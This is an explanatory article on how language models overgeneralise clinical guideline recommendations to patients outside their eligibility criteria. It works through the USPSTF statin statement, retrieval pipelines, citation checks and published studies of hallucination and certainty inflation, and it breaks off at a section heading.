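# Overgeneralisation of clinical guidelines by language models: recommendations extended to patients the guideline does not cover

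## What a clinical guideline covers and how a language model uses it

A clinical guideline is a document in which a panel of experts advises clinicians on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. Each recommendation applies to a particular group of patients, sometimes a narrow one. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes overgeneralise these recommendations. When a user asks about a patient outside the group, the model gives the recommendation anyway and presents it as the guideline's own.

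Clinical guidelines can be long, so people have good reason to ask a model about them. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) collected 300 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main guideline body in the United Kingdom, and found a mean length of 9,611 words. Few clinicians can read that much between appointments. But to judge whether a model's answer overreaches, a reader needs to know which patients the guideline covers, and often has to look in more than one place to find out.

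### The parts of a recommendation

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a sixteen-member panel that evaluates preventive care for people without symptoms. Its *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) recommends that clinicians prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to certain adults who have never had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack or stroke. The USPSTF still posted the same wording and grades in August 2026. The panel did not meet to take up recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026, and the November meeting dealt with cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and perinatal depression, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

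The recommendation has five parts. The population is adults without cardiovascular disease. The eligibility criteria require a patient to be 40 to 75 years old, to have at least one of four risk factors (diabetes, hypertension, smoking, or dyslipidaemia, which means abnormal blood fats), and to have an estimated risk of 10% or more of a cardiovascular event in the next ten years. The action is to prescribe a statin, usually at moderate intensity, once the clinician has explained the reasons and the patient agrees. The strength is grade B, which means clinicians should offer or provide the service. The certainty of the evidence is moderate.

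A patient must meet all the criteria at once, and a small change in one can change the recommendation. If the same patient had a ten-year risk of 8% instead of 10%, the recommendation would be grade C, under which clinicians offer a statin selectively and give more weight to the patient's preferences. Clinicians can estimate this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a calculator that uses age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, blood pressure treatment, diabetes and smoking. Many validation studies have found that it predicts more events than occur.

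The recommendation also does not apply to people whose low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol is above 190 mg/dL, or to people with known familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder that causes very high cholesterol. The graded sentence omits both limits, which the full statement gives under a separate heading on the patient population. This is the standard layout. In its guide to reading recommendations, the USPSTF puts the letter grade and the "bottom line" in the opening summary and the description of the population in a later section on practice.

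### Strength and certainty

Just over half of the world's guideline-developing organisations use a common system for strength and certainty called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), according to Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *The Semmelweis Framework*. The GRADE handbook defines certainty as how sure a panel can be that the estimated effects of a treatment are adequate to support a recommendation. Panels must rate certainty separately for each important outcome, on four levels from high to very low, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. In the WHO account of the method, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Panels then lower the rating for flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, for inconsistent or imprecise results, for publication bias, and for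 indirectness, which is the degree to which the patients studied differ from the patients the recommendation is for. They can raise it for observational studies, for instance when the effect is very large. Panels judge strength separately, using "recommend" for strong recommendations and "suggest" for conditional ones, which the American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* calls "weak". They make a conditional recommendation when certainty is low or when the right decision depends on the setting or on what the patient values. However, Nagavci and colleagues cite research in which up to half of the strong recommendations in GRADE-based guidelines rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

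The statin recommendation uses a different notation. Under the USPSTF's procedure manual, the panel grades a service by the size of its net benefit and how certain that benefit is. With moderate certainty, a moderate net benefit gets a B and a small one gets a C. A D advises against the service. When certainty is low, the panel gives no grade, however large the benefit might be, and issues an "I statement" (I for insufficient), which the manual does not count as a recommendation. Clinicians may still offer the service, provided that patients understand the uncertainty, though an I statement is easy to misread as a mild no.

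The letter grades also affect insurance coverage. According to AcademyHealth, most US insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient. A model that applies a B grade to a patient outside the recommendation may therefore mislead that patient about both insurance coverage and medical care.

### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a patient group for which a guideline gives no usable recommendation. The panel may have declared the evidence insufficient, not mentioned the group, or explicitly excluded it. The statin statement contains an example of each. The four patients below are invented. None of them has cardiovascular disease or takes a statin, and only patient D has an LDL cholesterol above 190 mg/dL.

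| Patient | What the 2022 statement contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A, aged 58, hypertension, ten-year risk of 12% | Prescribe a statin (grade B) | Covered |
| B, aged 79 | An I statement on starting a statin at 76 or older | Gap: evidence declared insufficient |
| C, aged 35, diabetes | No grade for anyone under 40 | Gap: silence |
| D, aged 50, familial hypercholesterolaemia | A note that the recommendations do not apply | Gap: explicit exclusion |

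Patient B is in a group for which the panel examined the evidence and could not reach a recommendation. The USPSTF reviewed 22 trials of statins for primary prevention (preventing a first event). In all but one, the mean age of participants was between 52 and 66. Across the trials that reported deaths, statins cut the relative risk of dying by 8%. The exception on age, PROSPER, enrolled people aged 70 to 82, and its primary prevention data showed no such reduction. The relative risk of death was 1.07, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.35, which is compatible with either a modest benefit or a real harm. A second trial, ALLHAT-LLT, reported separate results for participants aged 75 or older. Their hazard ratio for death was 1.36, with an interval (0.98 to 1.89) that also included no effect. That trial had other problems too, including many participants in the usual-care group who crossed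 over to treatment. This evidence is too weak to support a grade. Under its manual, the panel also tries to avoid an I statement for a subgroup unless there is a strong reason to think that the subgroup differs from everyone else.

The I statement applies only to starting a statin. When members of the public asked whether people over 75 who already take one should continue, the panel replied that its recommendation is about starting treatment. The statement therefore makes no recommendation on whether a 79-year-old who has taken a statin for ten years should stop or continue.

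Patient C has one of the four risk factors, so it is easy to overlook that C is under 40 and the graded recommendations start at 40. The panel mentions adults under 40 only in its list of research needs, where it asks for studies of long-term statin use at younger ages. C is arguably excluded too, since the statement describes its population as adults aged 40 or older. The distinction between silence and exclusion is small here, but it affects what a reader can do next, because the panel neither explains the age limit nor points to other guidance for C.

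For patient D it gives both. People with familial hypercholesterolaemia are at very high risk, and the panel refers clinicians to other organisations' guidelines for them. The exclusion is therefore not advice against a statin; if anything, the case for treatment is more pressing. D's exclusion is also the hardest of the four to spot from the graded sentence alone. A 50-year-old with dyslipidaemia and an estimated risk of, say, 11% meets every criterion in that sentence, and only the separate note on the population excludes people with familial hypercholesterolaemia.

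### Why gaps exist, and why panels should declare them

Most gaps in a guideline's coverage begin in the trials behind it. Researchers often exclude pregnant women, very old people and people with several chronic diseases, either to protect them or because other illnesses make the results harder to interpret. A panel that wants to advise on those groups then has little direct evidence. Trial enrolment also affects the criteria of existing recommendations. The USPSTF explained that it requires a risk factor in addition to the ten-year risk partly because the statin trials had enrolled only people with at least one risk factor.

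Disagreement among panel members can also leave gaps in a guideline. A USPSTF recommendation passes only if two thirds of the current members vote for it, and other panels set their own thresholds. Some gaps, like the one around patient D, exist because guideline bodies divide the work among themselves.

When a guideline contains nothing about a group of patients, a reader cannot tell whether the panel looked for studies and found none, found some but disagreed about them, or never asked the question. Nagavci and colleagues propose the Semmelweis Framework, a method for showing what each recommendation is based on. Under it, a panel that makes no recommendation must say so and state whether the reason was no evidence, inconclusive evidence or no consensus. If a recommendation would rely heavily on expert judgement and the panel cannot justify it, the panel should summarise the available evidence,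 explain why it made no recommendation and, if appropriate, call for research.

The framework is new, and its developers refined it on only 30 published recommendations without calculating how well reviewers agreed. Still, the rule is simple, and the statin statement already meets it for patient B, though not for patient C. This difference matters for software because a program can find and repeat a sentence that declares a gap only if the guideline contains one.

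A patient whom one guideline does not cover may be covered by another. In 2026 the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and partner societies issued a new cholesterol guideline. KSL's *Millions more Americans now eligible for statins. What new cholesterol guidelines mean* reported that it applies risk estimation to ages 30 to 79. HealthDay's *87.5 Million U.S. Adults Now Eligible for Statins Under New Guidelines* (2026) described an analysis of the guideline that found more than 93% of adults in their seventies eligible for a statin for primary prevention, and about 11% of those in their thirties. Patients B and C may well have a recommendation in this guideline. A model could therefore be right to suggest a statin for B if it cites the 2026 cholesterol guideline, but it would be wrong to attribute the same advice to the USPSTF.

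### What a language model does with the question

Suppose a clinician types in the details of patient B and asks what the USPSTF recommends. A model that works from its training alone cannot look up the statement. Its developers trained it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it could accurately predict the next token, or word fragment, in existing text. It answers by calculating how likely each possible next token is, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The statin statement probably influenced those parameters, as did textbooks, news reports and competing guidelines.

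Competing guidelines on statins differ. For someone with a ten-year risk of 8% and one risk factor, the USPSTF gives statin treatment a grade C, the 2018 guideline of the American cardiology societies recommended starting a statin, and a 2014 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense called for a shared decision between clinician and patient. A language model's calculation has no step that checks which document a phrase came from.

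Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts the guideline's text in the model's prompt. The system that Lewis and colleagues built on the NICE guidelines is typical and works in five steps.

1. Cut. The software divides the guidelines into short passages called chunks. It follows the headings first, then splits any passage longer than 600 tokens and merges those shorter than 200 with a neighbour. The 300 guidelines became 10,195 chunks.
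2. Index. A second model, an embedding model, converts each chunk into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. A separate keyword index gives rare words more weight than common ones.
3. Search. The software converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the chunks closest to it.
4. Insert. It pastes the best matches into the prompt, next to the question.
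5. Generate. The language model writes its answer token by token, as before, but now with the retrieved passages as part of the text it continues.

Each of these steps can lose the eligibility criteria, although the search can work well. In tests with 7,901 queries, the NICE system ranked the right chunk first for 81% and placed it in the top ten for 99.1%. For patient B, the right chunk would be the one with the I statement. But this kind of search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, and a passage on statins for 60-year-olds is quite similar to a question about statins for a 79-year-old. None of the five steps compares the patient's age with the age in the recommendation, unless the model happens to do so while it writes.

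## What counts as overgeneralisation, and how it differs from hallucination

No step in that process reliably compares the patient with the criteria, so a model asked about patient B, who is 79, can reply with the grade B recommendation for people aged 40 to 75. This reply is an overgeneralisation if it meets three conditions.

1. The guideline contains the recommendation, for some group of patients.
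2. The patient is outside that group, because at least one of the eligibility criteria does not hold.
3. The answer presents the recommendation as the guideline's advice for this patient.

None of the three conditions concerns whether the treatment would help. A model can overgeneralise and still recommend a good treatment, or give very bad advice without overgeneralising. This makes the definition narrow, but anyone with the guideline and the patient's record can check the conditions, even when the treatment's benefit is uncertain, as it is for patient B.

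A model can present its advice as the guideline's explicitly, by writing "the USPSTF recommends" or mentioning the grade, or implicitly, without naming the panel. If a clinician asks what the USPSTF recommends and the model replies "start a moderate-intensity statin", the clinician will reasonably take that as the panel's position. If the model instead said that the panel makes no recommendation about starting a statin at 79, and then gave good reasons for considering one anyway, that would be a justified extension.

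### What follows from a recommendation

A recommendation has the form of a rule: if a patient meets criteria K, do T. For the grade B statin recommendation, T is prescribing a statin, and K joins the eligibility criteria and the two exclusions:

K = no cardiovascular disease AND aged 40 to 75 AND at least one of the four risk factors AND a ten-year risk of 10% or more AND an LDL cholesterol no higher than 190 mg/dL AND no known familial hypercholesterolaemia

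The rule applies only when K holds. When K does not hold, as with patient B, the rule is compatible with either starting a statin or not starting one. To decide how to treat B, the clinician needs a different rule or their own judgement.

A reader can therefore make two mistakes. One is to conclude that the guideline recommends T for the patient anyway, which is overgeneralisation. The other is to conclude that the guideline recommends against T. Logicians call this denying the antecedent, and people do it easily because "if" often means "only if" in conversation. A model that tells patient B that the USPSTF advises against starting statins after 75 misreports the panel just as badly as one that overgeneralises, since the panel did not give a grade D.

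Overgeneralisation also amounts to using a looser list of criteria, K′, that omits some of the requirements in K. Dropping the upper age limit lets in patient B, and dropping the last two requirements lets in patient D. Every patient who meets K also meets K′, so a model that works from K′ still gives correct answers for everyone the recommendation covers. A researcher who tests the model only on covered patients will therefore find nothing wrong, however many requirements K′ leaves out.

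### Patients B, C and D

Suppose patient B has hypertension. The age that excludes B from the recommendation very probably also puts B's ten-year risk above 10%, because age weighs heavily in the risk calculator, as the USPSTF points out. B therefore meets every requirement except the age limit. If a model answers that B qualifies for a statin under the grade B recommendation, the answer meets all three conditions for overgeneralisation. It also directly contradicts the I statement.

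A clinician could still have reasons to treat B. The panel found that the relative benefit of statins did not appear to differ by age, although it warned that data on people over 75 are limited. A model can use that finding to argue for extending the recommendation to B, but its answer has to make clear that this is an extension.

Patient C is 35 and has diabetes. A model might answer that the USPSTF recommends statins for adults with diabetes. That answer mentions the risk factor but omits the age range and the ten-year risk. This is also overgeneralisation, but it is harder to refute than the answer about B because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

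The 2026 cholesterol guideline, which may cover C, uses 30-year risk estimates for people aged 30 to 59. KSL reported that under this guideline, clinicians may consider a statin even for someone whose ten-year risk is below 3%, if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. To apply this separate rule, C's clinician would need a 30-year estimate, which the USPSTF's recommendation does not use.

Patient D, who is 50 and has familial hypercholesterolaemia, is the hard case, because a statin is probably the right treatment. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* reproduces the 2026 guideline's Class 1 recommendation, the strongest class, for "maximally tolerated statin therapy" in adults with an LDL cholesterol of 190 mg/dL or more. If a model tells D's clinician that the USPSTF recommends a statin, it attributes a correct recommendation to the wrong source.

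This error matters because a recommendation consists of more than the name of a drug. The USPSTF's recommendation is usually for a moderate-intensity statin, while the 2026 guideline recommends giving as much statin treatment as the patient can tolerate and ruling out secondary causes of the high cholesterol. A clinician who trusted the attribution could easily undertreat D.

The answer is also right partly by luck. If D's estimated ten-year risk were 6%, a model applying the USPSTF's graded criteria would output that D does not qualify for a statin. A statin would still be appropriate, because the 2026 recommendation for people like D depends on LDL level.

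D therefore counts as overgeneralisation. A study that marked only the choice of treatment would score the answer as correct. To measure the error, researchers have to mark the treatment and the attribution separately.

### Neighbouring errors

On a wide enough definition, overgeneralisation is a form of hallucination, because a statement such as "the USPSTF recommends a statin for this 79-year-old" is false and nothing in the source supports it. The terms are still worth separating because overgeneralisation is harder to catch by checking the guideline. A reader who looks for an invented recommendation will not find it, but an overgeneralised one will be there, with the right grade beside it, and the reader may well stop checking without noticing that it does not cover the patient.

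The table applies this to three other errors as well. All the example answers are invented.

| Error | Example | What is false | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | "The USPSTF recommends a statin", about patient B, aged 79 | That the recommendation covers this patient | Compare the patient's features with the eligibility criteria (an applicability check) |
| Hallucination | "The USPSTF gives statins after 75 a grade A" | That the recommendation exists | Look for it in the cited document |
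| Certainty inflation | "You must take a statin", to a person with a ten-year risk of 8% | How firm the recommendation is | Compare the wording with the grade |
| Outdated guideline | The 2018 cardiology guideline, presented as current | That the guideline is still in force | Check the date and look for a replacement |
| Misread patient data | Advice for patient B as if B were 69 | A fact about the patient | Compare the details in the answer with the patient's record |

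An answer can accurately report a real recommendation, apply it to a patient who met its criteria, and be wrong only because the guideline has since been replaced. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaces the 2018 guideline. It came out on 13 March, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026). A model that cannot search and whose training data end before that date can draw only on the old guideline. This matters for someone with a ten-year risk of, say, 6%, because the new guideline lowered its thresholds and intermediate risk now starts at 5%.

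A model that misreads patient data can make the same recommendation as one that overgeneralises. Suppose patient B is 79, an age the USPSTF statin recommendation does not cover. If a model writes that B is 69 and should start a statin, it has applied the guideline correctly but to the wrong age. If it writes that B is 79 and should start a statin because the USPSTF recommends it, it has overgeneralised. If it recommends the statin without mentioning B's age, a reader cannot tell which error it made. This is a good reason to have models restate the facts they rely on.

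Sometimes the record lacks a fact that the criteria require. If nobody has measured a patient's cholesterol, a clinician cannot calculate the ten-year risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations. A model that gives the grade B recommendation anyway does so too early, although the patient may turn out to meet the criteria. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025), a review of work on matching patients to trial entry criteria, calls such errors "premature decisions".

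### Why a citation check passes the answer

When a model cites sources, a person or a program can check the answer by splitting it into claims and deciding whether the passage cited for each claim supports it. This works well against invented recommendations, because the cited passage either does not exist or is about something else.

Now take an overgeneralised answer about patient B:

- "The USPSTF recommends a statin for adults with hypertension and a ten-year risk of 10% or more." The citation leads to the grade B recommendation, which does contain the drug, the risk factor and the threshold.
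- "Your patient has hypertension and a ten-year risk of 30%." This comes from the patient's record and needs no citation.
- "So your patient should start a statin."

A checker who reviews each claim separately will probably accept them all. The first claim omits the age range, but few checkers would reject it for that alone, because it is an incomplete paraphrase rather than an invention. The error is in the word "so", which connects a true statement about the guideline to a true statement about the patient, a connection that no passage in the guideline makes.

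A stricter check could catch this for patient B. If the model had written "the USPSTF recommends a statin for this 79-year-old", a checker who compared that claim with the graded sentence would see "40 to 75" and reject it. But the checker would then be comparing the patient's features with the eligibility criteria, which makes the citation check an applicability check.

Even the strict version fails for patient D, because the graded sentence fully supports the claim. The checker would find D's exclusion only by reading a part of the statement that the model did not cite.

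A test of whether a model knows a guideline can miss failures to follow it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) measured knowledge and use separately in eight leading models. The models recognised guideline content 71.1% to 89.6% of the time, but followed it in multi-turn conversations only 21.8% to 63.2% of the time. On a subset of 6,632 recommendations that matter most for safety, recognition was higher than on the full set, but adherence was lower.

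The gap between these figures makes it hard to argue that a model that can reproduce a recommendation will also apply it to the right patients. The gap does not measure overgeneralisation itself, because a model can fail to follow a guideline in many other ways.

### Published labels do not separate these errors

In the medical literature, researchers have reported overgeneralisation under other names, most often hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". This definition covers every row of the table above.

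Their taxonomy has twelve types. Recommending amoxicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy is an "input-conflicting hallucination". Recommending an outdated or non-existent protocol for high blood pressure is a "memory-based hallucination", a label that covers two different errors. No type is specifically for a real recommendation given to the wrong patient.

In the paper's closest example, a model recommended tetracycline for a woman 28 weeks pregnant with suspected Lyme disease. Kim and colleagues list this as incorrect patient management and note that amoxicillin is safe and effective in pregnancy. Doctors treat Lyme disease in other adults with a drug of the tetracycline class, so the recommendation looks very much like standard advice extended to a patient it was not meant for. But the quoted answer does not mention a guideline, so it does not meet the attribution condition.

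Misleading advice can harm a patient whatever its cause, so a hospital that wants to count dangerous answers may not need to separate overgeneralisation from hallucination. The wide definition is less useful for preventing those answers, because the two errors require different checks. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also combines them, by including in its account of hallucination models that extrapolate from unrelated patterns when given a rare disease or an atypical patient.

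#### The 2023 study of cancer guidelines

Overgeneralisation and hallucination are also hard to tell apart in an early study of ChatGPT, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (2023). Chen, Kann and colleagues compared answers from GPT-3.5, now several generations old, with the 2021 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which doctors across the United States use. They wrote 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancers and asked about each in four wordings, which made 104 prompts. Three oncologists scored each answer, and the majority decided.

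The model recommended at least one treatment in 102 of the 104 answers. All 102 included a treatment that matched the guidelines, but 35 also included one or more that did not fully match. The researchers classed 13 of the 104 answers (12.5%) as hallucinated, meaning they contained a treatment that was "not part of any recommended treatment". According to the paper, these were mainly local treatments for advanced disease, targeted therapy and immunotherapy.

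The Harvard Gazette's *Need cancer treatment advice?* described the hallucinated treatments as "entirely absent from NCCN guidelines" and gave curative therapy for incurable cancers as an example. This cannot be literally true of local treatment, because surgery and radiotherapy aimed at a single tumour are standard in cancer guidelines for patients whose disease has not spread. Recommending curative local treatment for an incurable cancer extends an existing recommendation to a patient outside its criteria, which is much closer to overgeneralisation than to invention.

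The 12.5% is not an early measurement of overgeneralisation, however. Chen and colleagues did not report how many of the 13 answers were of each kind, but they did break them down by prompt. Nine came from prompts about localised cancer, one from a prompt that did not specify the extent, and three from prompts about advanced cancer, so on the study's labels, local treatment of advanced disease can account for at most three of the 13.

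Only one of the four prompt wordings asked for the treatment "according to NCCN", and it produced one of the 13 hallucinated answers. The other 12 came from questions that mention no guideline, such as "How do you treat" a given cancer. Those answers presented their advice as the guideline's only if the model brought up the NCCN unprompted.

The study does distinguish well between hallucinated treatments and treatments that were simply newer than its reference text. The researchers checked whether any of the hallucinated treatments had entered the NCCN guidelines after 2021, and none had.

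All three oncologists agreed on only 322 of 520 scores (61.9%). The disagreements mostly arose from unclear answers, although the researchers thought different readings of the guidelines may also have contributed.

#### Hallucination and confabulation at a sarcoma board

Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, distinguished hallucination, defined as made-up clinical facts that were not in the input, from confabulation, defined as fluent and plausible output that was factually wrong. Most studies use one label for both. The researchers used the records of a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment, at the University Hospital Tübingen in Germany. They gave GPT-4o the referral letters of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and asked it to extract the facts and recommend treatment under the German guideline. Two sarcoma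 experts then scored the recommendations against the board's decisions and checked for hallucination and confabulation.

They found four cases, two of each. The table of errors given earlier would sort them differently.

| What GPT-4o did | Label in the study | Closest error in the table above |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a translocation, where the letter documented an amplification of the MDM2 gene | Hallucination | Misread patient data |
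| Treated the patient as having had surgery, and so recommended radiotherapy of the kind given afterwards | Hallucination | Misread patient data |
| Recommended a PET-CT scan that the guideline does not support | Confabulation | Hallucination |
| Misinterpreted tumour markers that doctors had ordered because of an earlier rectal cancer | Confabulation | Misread patient data |

The PET-CT case shows how inconsistently the two terms are used. Most of the literature would call a recommendation that the guideline does not contain a hallucination, but here it is labelled an overgeneralisation. That label would fit if the guideline endorsed PET-CT for some other group of sarcoma patients. Dehdab and colleagues write that the guideline does not endorse the scan for managing soft tissue sarcoma, which suggests that the recommendation is a hallucination.

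The experts labelled four errors in 138 patients, but they searched for hallucination and confabulation separately from scoring the advice. They gave zero for the order and timing of treatment in 32 of the 138 cases, and zero for the choice of chemotherapy in 18 of the 64 cases where that applied. Most of the wrong advice therefore has no error label, and some of it could be overgeneralisation. The scoring guide's example of a zero for ignoring the patient's circumstances is recommending more doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that is correct for the disease, to someone who has already had the maximum lifetime dose. Four cases received a zero on this criterion, but the paper does not describe them.

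The review of trial recruitment comes closer to a workable scheme. It acknowledges that the field has no single accepted taxonomy and that existing error types overlap, then sorts errors by where they arise. One group includes mistakes in extracting information from the patient's data or the trial criteria, such as a missed negation or a wrong unit. Another includes cases where a model contradicts explicit information in the prompt, sometimes because it recalls the relevant knowledge correctly but does not apply the context. This last error fairly describes what happens with patient B, but the scheme was built for trials, which do not involve a guideline's authority.

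### Certainty inflation in answers about endoscopy

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures for a related error, certainty inflation, in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. They used four guidelines from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which cover follow-up after bowel cancer treatment, follow-up after polyp removal, inherited bowel cancer risk, and techniques for removing polyps. The guidelines contain 59 statements in total, each graded for its strength and the quality of its evidence.

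The researchers wrote a short patient case for each statement and, in December 2025, asked GPT-5 (version 5.2) for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three experts gave each answer two yes-or-no scores. An answer was adherent if its content agreed with the statement, and calibrated if its tone suited the statement's strength and evidence. Using "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation, for example, counted as uncalibrated. The experts agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.85 for adherence and 0.91 for calibration, where 1 is perfect agreement.

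| Statements | Number | Adherent | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, ordinary prompt | 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Strong recommendations | 44 | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak recommendations | 15 | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| All, revised prompt | 59 | 96.6% | 94.9% |

GPT-5 reproduced the content of weak recommendations as accurately as that of strong ones, but it got the tone right for only five of the 15 weak ones. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, with 44 calibrated answers overall but 43 when divided by strength and 45 when divided by evidence. A difference of one answer would not change the pattern.

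The results also call for caution because the researchers tested one model, collected one answer per case, and had only 15 weak recommendations. The experts knew how strong each recommendation was when they judged the tone, and one of them had helped write the cases. The researchers considered knowing the strength unavoidable, since judging calibration means comparing an answer with the recommendation's grade, but it could have made the experts quicker to object to a "should".

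For the last row of the table, Maida and colleagues resubmitted all 59 cases with a revised prompt, in which they told the model to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. The number of calibrated answers rose from 44 to 56. Adherence rose by three answers, which could easily be chance.

The researchers rightly call this a proof of concept, because they told the model to do what the experts then assessed. The prompt did not supply the grades, so either GPT-5 could retrieve or recall them when told to, or it just wrote more cautiously, and the overall score does not distinguish between these explanations.

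Maida and colleagues distinguish certainty inflation from hallucination, and it also differs from overgeneralisation. They wrote each case from the statement it was meant to test, so every patient met the criteria. Their study therefore could not show whether GPT-5 gives these recommendations to patients outside the criteria.

The two errors are still related, because in both the model drops a qualification that the panel included on purpose, and the reader thinks the panel supports the treatment more than it does. A weak recommendation allows patients to decline according to their own values. When a model turns it into an instruction, it pushes the treatment on some patients whom the guideline covers but for whom the panel left the choice open.

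A single answer can contain both errors. For a 60-year-old smoker with a ten-year risk of 8%, the USPSTF's recommendation is grade C. If a model replies that the panel recommends prescribing a statin, grade B, it has overgeneralised the grade B recommendation, whose threshold is 10%. It has also overstated the strength of the grade C recommendation, which does cover this patient. No weak recommendation covers patient B, so the second error cannot occur there.

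This is also why the revised prompt is unlikely to be enough for a patient like B. It directs the model to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, but contains no instruction to check whether the patient qualifies. A model could follow it fully and reply that the USPSTF recommends a statin for B with grade B and moderate certainty. The grade and certainty would be correct, but the recommendation only covers people aged 40 to 75.

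## When extending a recommendation is justified

The USPSTF statement doesn't forbid a doctor from prescribing a statin to patient B. Doctors often treat people outside the criteria, because patients who differ from the trial participants still need treatment. *Physician Perspectives on Reducing Curative Cancer Treatment Intensity* describes interviews with 39 cancer physicians. Of these, 24 (61.5%) were comfortable applying trial results to patients whose age or race the trials had represented poorly, and another 12 were comfortable in some cases. Many reasoned that age and race were secondary if the tumours were biologically similar.

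A model's answer overgeneralises when it extends a recommendation beyond the guideline's criteria and presents the extended advice as the guideline's own. Going beyond the criteria does not by itself make the answer wrong. Even when the answer makes the extension clear, the reasons for it can be poor, and people in medicine disagree about what a good reason is.

Most of that disagreement is about an earlier step, in which a panel extends trial results to the population in its recommendation. A clinician may then extend the recommendation to someone outside that population. Much the same reasons apply at both steps, but by the second the panel may already have considered the patient's group and declined to make a recommendation, as the USPSTF did for patient B. A clinician who still extends the recommendation should know this and be able to justify doing so despite the panel's decision.

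### Extending by default

*How to generalize efficacy results of randomized trials* (Post, de Beer and Guyatt, 2013) reviews other researchers' methods for applying trial results to patients the trials left out. One method is to apply the results only to patients whom the trial represented well enough. Another is to look for observational studies that included the missing patients. Post and colleagues preferred simple extrapolation, which means assuming that a treatment's relative effect stays the same unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. The relative effect is the proportion by which a treatment changes a risk, such as a quarter fewer heart attacks.

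The best argument for extending a recommendation is the evidence from pooled trials, in which a treatment's relative effect usually varies little from one trial to the next and seldom differs much between subgroups of patients. In trials of blood pressure drugs, for example, the relative reduction in major cardiovascular events did not vary by age. If effects are this stable, a doctor who waits for a trial in people exactly like the patient will withhold a treatment that would probably have helped. Post and colleagues expected most of the compelling reasons against extending a recommendation to involve rare side effects, and they considered observational studies the best source of evidence on those.

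Some extensions hold up when researchers check them. *Chemotherapy effectiveness in trial-underrepresented groups with early breast cancer* used observational data to study women aged 70 or over and women with several other illnesses. The results supported applying the trials' estimates of benefit to both groups, although observational data should be interpreted with caution.

### Extending only with support

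Fuller replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Rationality and the generalization of randomized controlled trial evidence*. His main objection was that the evidence for stable effects comes from pooled trials, which tend to have similar entry criteria. Agreement among them shows only that a result is reproducible in similar people, and is weak evidence about the many people whom most of the trials excluded. Fuller cites a review of 283 trials in major medical journals, of which 81.3% excluded patients because of common additional illnesses, 54.1% because of commonly prescribed drugs and 38.5% because of older age. The blood pressure result covers one type of drug and one patient characteristic, and Post and colleagues themselves gave examples of treatments whose relative effect did vary with age.

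Fuller also said the word "compelling" creates a double standard. A doctor needs a compelling reason not to extend a result, but the only reason offered for extending it is the general claim that effects are stable. Without that claim, the doctor has only a trial in which the treatment worked for the participants. *Randomised trials in context* summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it, but the claim that it will help people in a different population needs further evidence.

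The default of extending treatment to a patient unless someone gives a reason not to is also hard to overturn. As Fuller reads them, Post and colleagues would not accept an observational study as grounds for refusing to extend treatment, even if its participants resembled the patient more closely than the trial's did. And the less researchers have studied a group, the fewer reasons against extending treatment they will have found, so the default makes it easiest to extend treatment to the patients about whom least is known.

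Guyatt, who co-wrote the 2013 review, has since restated the case for the default with Iorio and colleagues in *Core GRADE 5* (2025). They maintain that relative effects seldom truly differ with characteristics such as age, ethnic background or additional illnesses, and that even indirect evidence of very low certainty is a better basis for decisions than no evidence. Their position has considerable merit, since a strict demand for support would most disadvantage the patients whom trials exclude. Fuller accepts that a more careful approach might lead doctors to judge fewer treatments effective in understudied groups. He sees this as humility about what medicine knows and denies that it means giving up on treatment.

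Fuller seems right that a stable effect among trial participants is weak grounds for confidence about people the trials excluded. But a doctor treating an excluded patient still has to make a decision, and the trial result is often the best place to start.

The strict and permissive rules both require someone to look for differences between the patient and the people in the trials, so the disagreement between them matters less when judging a model's answer. A model that gives patient B the grade B recommendation without considering the patient's age has not done this, so its answer fails both rules. Both rules concern whether a treatment works, and satisfying either one does not make the extended advice a USPSTF recommendation.

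### Baseline risk can reverse the advice

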